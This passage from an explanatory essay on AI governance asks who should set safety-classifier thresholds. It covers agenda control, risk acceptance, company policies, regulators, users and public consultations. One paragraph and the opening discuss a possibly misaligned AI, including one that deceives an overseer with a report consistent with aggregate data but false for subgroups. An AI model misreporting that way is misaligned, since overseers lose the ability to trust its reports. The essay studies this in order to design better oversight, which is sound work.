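The possible gain is now three times the possible loss. Someone with a weight of 40% and someone with a weight of 62.5% disagree about whether to use the AI with unlimited information, but both prefer the limited version to treating nobody. The less cautious person would still rather have unlimited information. Technical work has narrowed the disagreement without showing which weight is right.

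Fudenberg and Liang's model also implies that relying on an AI is safest where the decision is already close to even, because the designer can then do most to limit the harm from a misaligned AI. They add two older groups, in which the treatment helps 70% and 10% of patients. As the designer puts more weight on the worst case, they should stop relying on the AI first in the 10% group, at a weight of about 56%, then in the 70% group, at about 71%, and last in the group where the treatment helps four ninths of patients, at about 90%.

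In the model, an AI is either wholly aligned or wholly misaligned, and the hospital decides only once, whereas a real hospital could watch the results and change its decision. Fudenberg and Liang also start by assuming that a harmful treatment is exactly as bad as a helpful one is good. When they relax that assumption, the threshold for treating moves from a half to the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. This is the cost rule again, and somebody still has to supply the values for harm and benefit.

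### When somebody else writes the menu

A group can have full authority over a decision and still have little control over the result. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) begins with a large flying club that was choosing which aircraft to make available to its members. Earlier meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine were members and had a chance to shape the agenda. They used the order of the questions to steer the club towards the fleet they wanted, then studied the method in laboratory committees. They concluded that someone can sometimes control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but they did not know how wide a range of circumstances this applied to.

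An invented example with the four settings from the earlier table, from the loosest (L) through A and B to the strictest (S), shows how this can happen. Suppose a board has nine members. Three favour L, two A, two B and two S, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite. The two who favour A have B as their second choice. In a straight vote, A would beat any other setting, including B by five votes to four. But the chair can split the decision into steps:

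| | First agenda | Second agenda |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | Adopt A? No, 7–2 | Adopt A? No, 7–2 |
| Second vote | L or something stricter? Stricter, 6–3 | Adopt B? No, 5–4 |
| Third vote | B or S? B, 7–2 | L or S? L, 5–4 |
| Result | B | L |

At each step, members vote for whatever keeps their favourite remaining option available, without anyone lying or changing their mind. Members could resist by looking ahead, but only if they knew the later questions and how their colleagues would vote. The board could also protect itself by comparing the settings two at a time, since A wins every such vote.

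A chair who can limit the vote to one proposal may have even more power. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses local spending decisions in which voters either accept an official proposal or get the status quo, which is usually fixed by law. The worse the status quo is for voters, the further the proposal can be from what they want and still pass. A board that would prefer A may approve B if the only alternative is to delay a launch for months. In its public account, Anthropic compared its June biology classifier only with such a delay, although the directors may have seen other options.

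People who notice that a chair is using the agenda unfairly may do little about it. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports a laboratory experiment in which chairs chose the order of a committee's votes on a known series of proposals. The chairs arranged the order in their own favour, and other members punished them only weakly. This was partly because chairs returned favours more often than other members did, so members benefited from staying on good terms with them.

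A report can also mislead an overseer who checks it against the available data. In an earlier version of *Friend or Foe* by Fudenberg and Liang (2025), an AI reports on a treatment that helps 40% of patients. The AI claims that the treatment helps two thirds of one group, which makes up 60% of patients, and nobody else. These figures match the overall rate of 40%, so the overseer finds nothing wrong and treats the larger group. In fact, the treatment helps nobody in that group and would have helped everybody in the other. An overseer who can check only totals therefore needs somebody else to test a sample of individual cases.

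Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the benefits that come with it and the other options on the menu, so no level of risk is acceptable in itself. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept options, not risks. Someone may take a job they consider far too dangerous because they have no better way to earn a living. The same person would refuse it if a safer job paid as well.

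If Fischhoff and colleagues are right, a board that approves a 1% miss rate may not find 1% acceptable, only better than the other two options it was shown. A later team that treats 1% as an agreed standard could keep it after a better classifier becomes available. A board can prevent this by recording the options it rejected along with the one it chose, and by reopening the decision when a new option appears.

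### Who decides in late 2026

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, covers catastrophic risks. Staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and other employees comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk.

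Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of changes, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers models that can automate AI research to a high degree and its public version leaves out important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic wants to work towards having the review finished before the decision is made.

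The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The officer also interprets the policy and approves relevant decisions about models. This concentrates knowledge in people who can act on it quickly, but it means that the same officer helps write the rules, applies them and resolves doubts about their meaning. The policy's governance section does not name anyone who sets a classifier's threshold, the kind of decision that determined how much of Fable 5 biologists could use.

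OpenAI also gives its executives the final decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the recommendations its Safety Advisory Group can make, from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger safeguards. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, OpenAI accepted a constraint on its board when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure. In decisions about safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, not stockholders' financial interests. The rule applies only to directors, so an executive who writes the options for them may still be thinking about revenue.

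European and American rules mostly require companies to explain their choices. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, each company defines its own risk tiers, justifies them, and decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore set different limits and both follow the code, as long as each can defend them to the EU's AI Office. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to serve as both the framework required by California's frontier AI law and the public summary called for in the EU code. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself, remains the basis for how the company manages the most serious risks.

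The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, adds outside auditors. An audit of internal controls can show that a company followed its own procedure without showing that it chose a sensible threshold. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy has the same limit because it covers procedure, not results.

### Developers

Developers know the most about their own systems. They can run a classifier at 40 thresholds in an afternoon, and they see real requests, new jailbreaks and complaints before anyone else. Any other overseer would have to get most of this information from them. Developers can also correct a bad setting within hours.

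Companies have an incentive to set the threshold too high, because they lose customers when they block harmless requests but bear only part of the harm when a dangerous one gets through. Suppose letting a dangerous request through is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so a company should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If the company bears all the harm from wrongful blocks but only a tenth of the harm from misses, it will act as though the ratio were about 100 and set the threshold at about 1%. It can do this without being dishonest, by counting only the costs that appear in its own accounts.

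Legal liability could correct the ratio by making the company pay for more of the harm. This should work fairly well for moderate harms with an identifiable cause, such as an agent that deletes a customer's database. It works badly for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, or for an attack that nobody can trace to a particular model.

Competition adds to the problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore declines to promise that it will meet its own recommendations for the industry regardless of what others do. The argument may be correct, but any company can use it to justify a looser setting by pointing to the others' behaviour. GovAI sees some value in the Risk Reports here, because they let Anthropic announce that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even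 when the company decides to proceed. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety case is adequate.

### Independent boards and auditors

A board whose members have no financial stake in the company can put more weight on harm to outsiders. Anthropic (2026) describes the members of its Trust as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. Such a board can also see information that the company would not make public, and it can take longer over a decision than a product team.

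The objection to independent bodies is that they depend on management for most of what they know. The agenda experiments and the Challenger accident suggest how much this could matter. NASA's senior decision-makers never learned that the contractor's engineers opposed the Challenger launch. Outside investors can also pressure independent bodies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects Anthropic's planned share offering to put increasing pressure on its unusual governance. New shareholders may accept a cautious launch setting more easily in a year of rising revenue.

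A board can reduce its dependence by commissioning its own evidence, so the Trust's new power to request a review and approve the reviewers could be more useful than another briefing. But the trustees still have to know when to use this power. If a rule triggered a review automatically, for instance whenever a company loosened a threshold for biological or cybersecurity requests, no one would have to become suspicious first.

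Auditors are better suited to checking a choice than to making it. An auditor can establish whether a classifier misses 1% of attacks, but has no special claim to decide that 1% is low enough. An auditor who recommended the setting would also have a reason to defend it at the next audit. Developers also usually pay their auditors. Anthropic's policy tries to address this conflict of interest by excluding reviewers who hold a financial interest in the company or whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with AI developers. Perhaps few organisations have both that independence and enough expertise.

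### Regulators

A regulator can impose rules on every competitor at once, so a careful company need not lose business to a careless one. Elected governments can also claim to act for people who never use the product but could be harmed by it. Courts and legislatures can overrule a regulator, and customers have no similar power over a company.

Regulators often know less than developers and act more slowly. They also have unbalanced incentives of their own, because the public is more likely to blame an official for a disaster than for thousands of small inconveniences. In the same case, where the threshold should be 0.1%, an official who feels the full harm of misses but only a tenth of the harm of wrongful blocks acts as though a miss were 9,990 times as bad as a wrongful block and chooses a threshold of about 0.01%. The bias can also go the other way, as it may when police set their own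 face-matching threshold and notice lost leads most.

Susan Dudley and Zhoudan Xie argue in *Nudging the Nudger* (2022) that regulators are prone to the same errors of judgment they try to correct in others. Officials may overestimate risks that have been in the news, look for evidence that supports a rule they already favour, or become overconfident because they specialise in one problem. Dudley and Xie think that the institutions around regulators can strengthen or counteract these biases, so governments should design regulators' choice architecture as carefully as they design consumers'.

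This is a reason to improve regulators more than to leave the choice to companies, whose staff also have biases and face less outside scrutiny. Officials could be required to consider several options before drafting a rule, and to publish a forecast of its effects for someone else to check later. A regulator might also set a maximum miss rate for the worst harms, rather than a threshold for each product, and let companies find the setting that meets it with the fewest wrongful blocks. Governments without such intermediate tools may have to use much blunter ones, such as the export-control order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

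### Deployers and users

Deployers and users know what the system is for. A hospital, a games company and a firm that tests network security would have good reasons to choose different filters for the same model, and its developer can't anticipate all of them. Wrongful blocks also affect users directly.

The people who choose the operating point are often not the ones who could be hurt. A user who turns off a filter on dangerous chemistry bears almost none of the risk to strangers. Users can also have the formal power to decide but too little information or time to use it well, as people found in Yan's experiment when they set their own permission rules for an AI assistant. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion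 of control. They argue that a person can intervene only if they understand when to act and have the power to do so.

Companies can deal with much of this by giving users control over the risks that mainly affect themselves. Someone running a coding agent on their own files can reasonably decide how often it should ask before deleting one, but shouldn't decide how readily the model helps with pathogens, since that puts other people at risk. Many cases fall in between, such as an agent that sends emails for the user. For those, a deployer might let users choose among a few settings that all keep the risk to other people below a limit set by someone else.

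### The affected public

Everyone else may be exposed to the harm without having agreed to it. This gives them a strong claim to a say, especially when they can't avoid the system. For example, nobody can opt out of a pandemic, and a person whose custody photograph is in a police database can't switch to a different system.

Most people know little about classifiers, and if they answer a survey without preparation, their answers may depend on how the questions are worded. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of students the same choice about 600 lives in different words, and the majorities chose opposite options. A company that ran such a survey could therefore get the mandate it wanted by choosing the wording. The affected group can also be hard to identify in advance, since no one knows who the victims of a future cyberattack will be.

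Members of the public could say how many wrongful blocks they would accept to prevent one miss of a given kind, and leave engineers to work out the threshold. Organisers could describe both kinds of error and test whether people had understood the question before counting their answers. A smaller group with several days and access to experts on different sides would probably do better than a large online poll. If the group's answers still changed with the wording, the organisers should report a range instead of an average.

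### What public consultations have changed

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, the list of principles that guides its training. Participants voted on one another's proposed rules and could add their own. Researchers turned the popular rules into a public constitution, which shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written. They then trained a model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

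This was an experiment, and Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public's. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, on respecting the rights of disabled people. The researchers also had a good deal of power over the result, because they removed duplicate and irrelevant proposals and decided how to turn the rest into principles.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers that a model might give to questions on contested subjects, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec. People mostly agreed with the existing rules. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted possible changes, adopted some and declined or postponed others. This consultation had a more direct effect than Anthropic's because it changed a document that OpenAI uses to guide its products. But OpenAI chose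 the questions, wrote the proposed changes and decided which to accept.

Neither exercise asked people how many harmless requests a system should block to stop one harmful one. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a much larger survey that asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. Such answers can help a company decide what to build, but not where to set a refusal threshold. A survey of users also leaves out people who could be harmed without using the product.

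A consultation has more influence if the company says beforehand what it will do with the result. It could promise, for example, to adopt the public's median ratio between misses and wrongful blocks unless it publishes a reason for rejecting it. Participants could then tell whether they had changed anything.

### Dividing the work

Developers know the most, the public has the most at stake, and regulators and independent boards have incentives somewhere between those of developers and the public. No group has the best claim on every count, which is a reason to divide the work among them. The table shows one way to do this for a release that could harm people outside the company.

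| Task | Who might do it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the error rates | The developer's engineers, with outside testers repeating some of the tests | They agree on the tests before seeing any results |
| Presenting the options | Staff who don't report to the product team | They use a fixed template and include every setting that no other setting dominates |
| Choosing the setting | The company, within limits set by a regulator or independent board | The overseer writes down a cost ratio first and can ask for settings that are not on the list |
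| Reviewing the choice | People who took no part in it | They see the original options and the errors that occurred after release |

Having different people measure the tradeoff and choose the operating point makes it harder for someone who wants a launch to pick the most favorable test. It also matters that someone other than the chooser presents the options, for the reasons the flying club illustrates. This separation helps least when the presenters want the same thing as the people who will profit, so it is important who can promote or dismiss them.

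Several reviews are not much better than one if all the reviewers rely on the same evidence. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of approving an unsafe release, and any of them can veto it. If they judge independently, the release passes only 2.7% of the time. If they all rely on the same report and are always misled together, it passes 30% of the time. Spending money on a second set of measurements may therefore do more good than spending it on another committee.

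Vetoes also block some safe releases. If the three reviews are independent, a safe release passes all of them only 73% of the time, compared with 90% for one review. The extra caution is worthwhile for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not for a filter on rude jokes. A company could require one review for most changes and more only when a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse.

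Another risk is that everyone assumes someone else is responsible. The people who measure performance may expect the board to judge whether the tests were adequate, while the board assumes they were. Gaube and colleagues recommend assigning oversight tasks explicitly, and distinguish three layers: people who correct individual outputs as they happen, people who monitor the system over time and redesign it, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. A radiologist who corrects one scan can't fix a bad threshold alone, and so needs a way to report it to someone who can. That person also needs to see how often the problem occurs.

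In an emergency, such as when attackers find a serious jailbreak overnight, the developer should be able to tighten a classifier without waiting for a board. The change could expire after two weeks unless the usual overseer renewed it after considering both error rates. Loosening a classifier in an emergency is harder to justify because wrongful blocks seldom do irreversible harm, although they can when the system gives medical advice or helps defend a network under attack.

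Small deployers can't afford a separate team for each task, but even a firm with five employees could have one person test the settings and list the errors. Before seeing that list, a second person could decide how many wrongful blocks to accept in order to prevent one miss.
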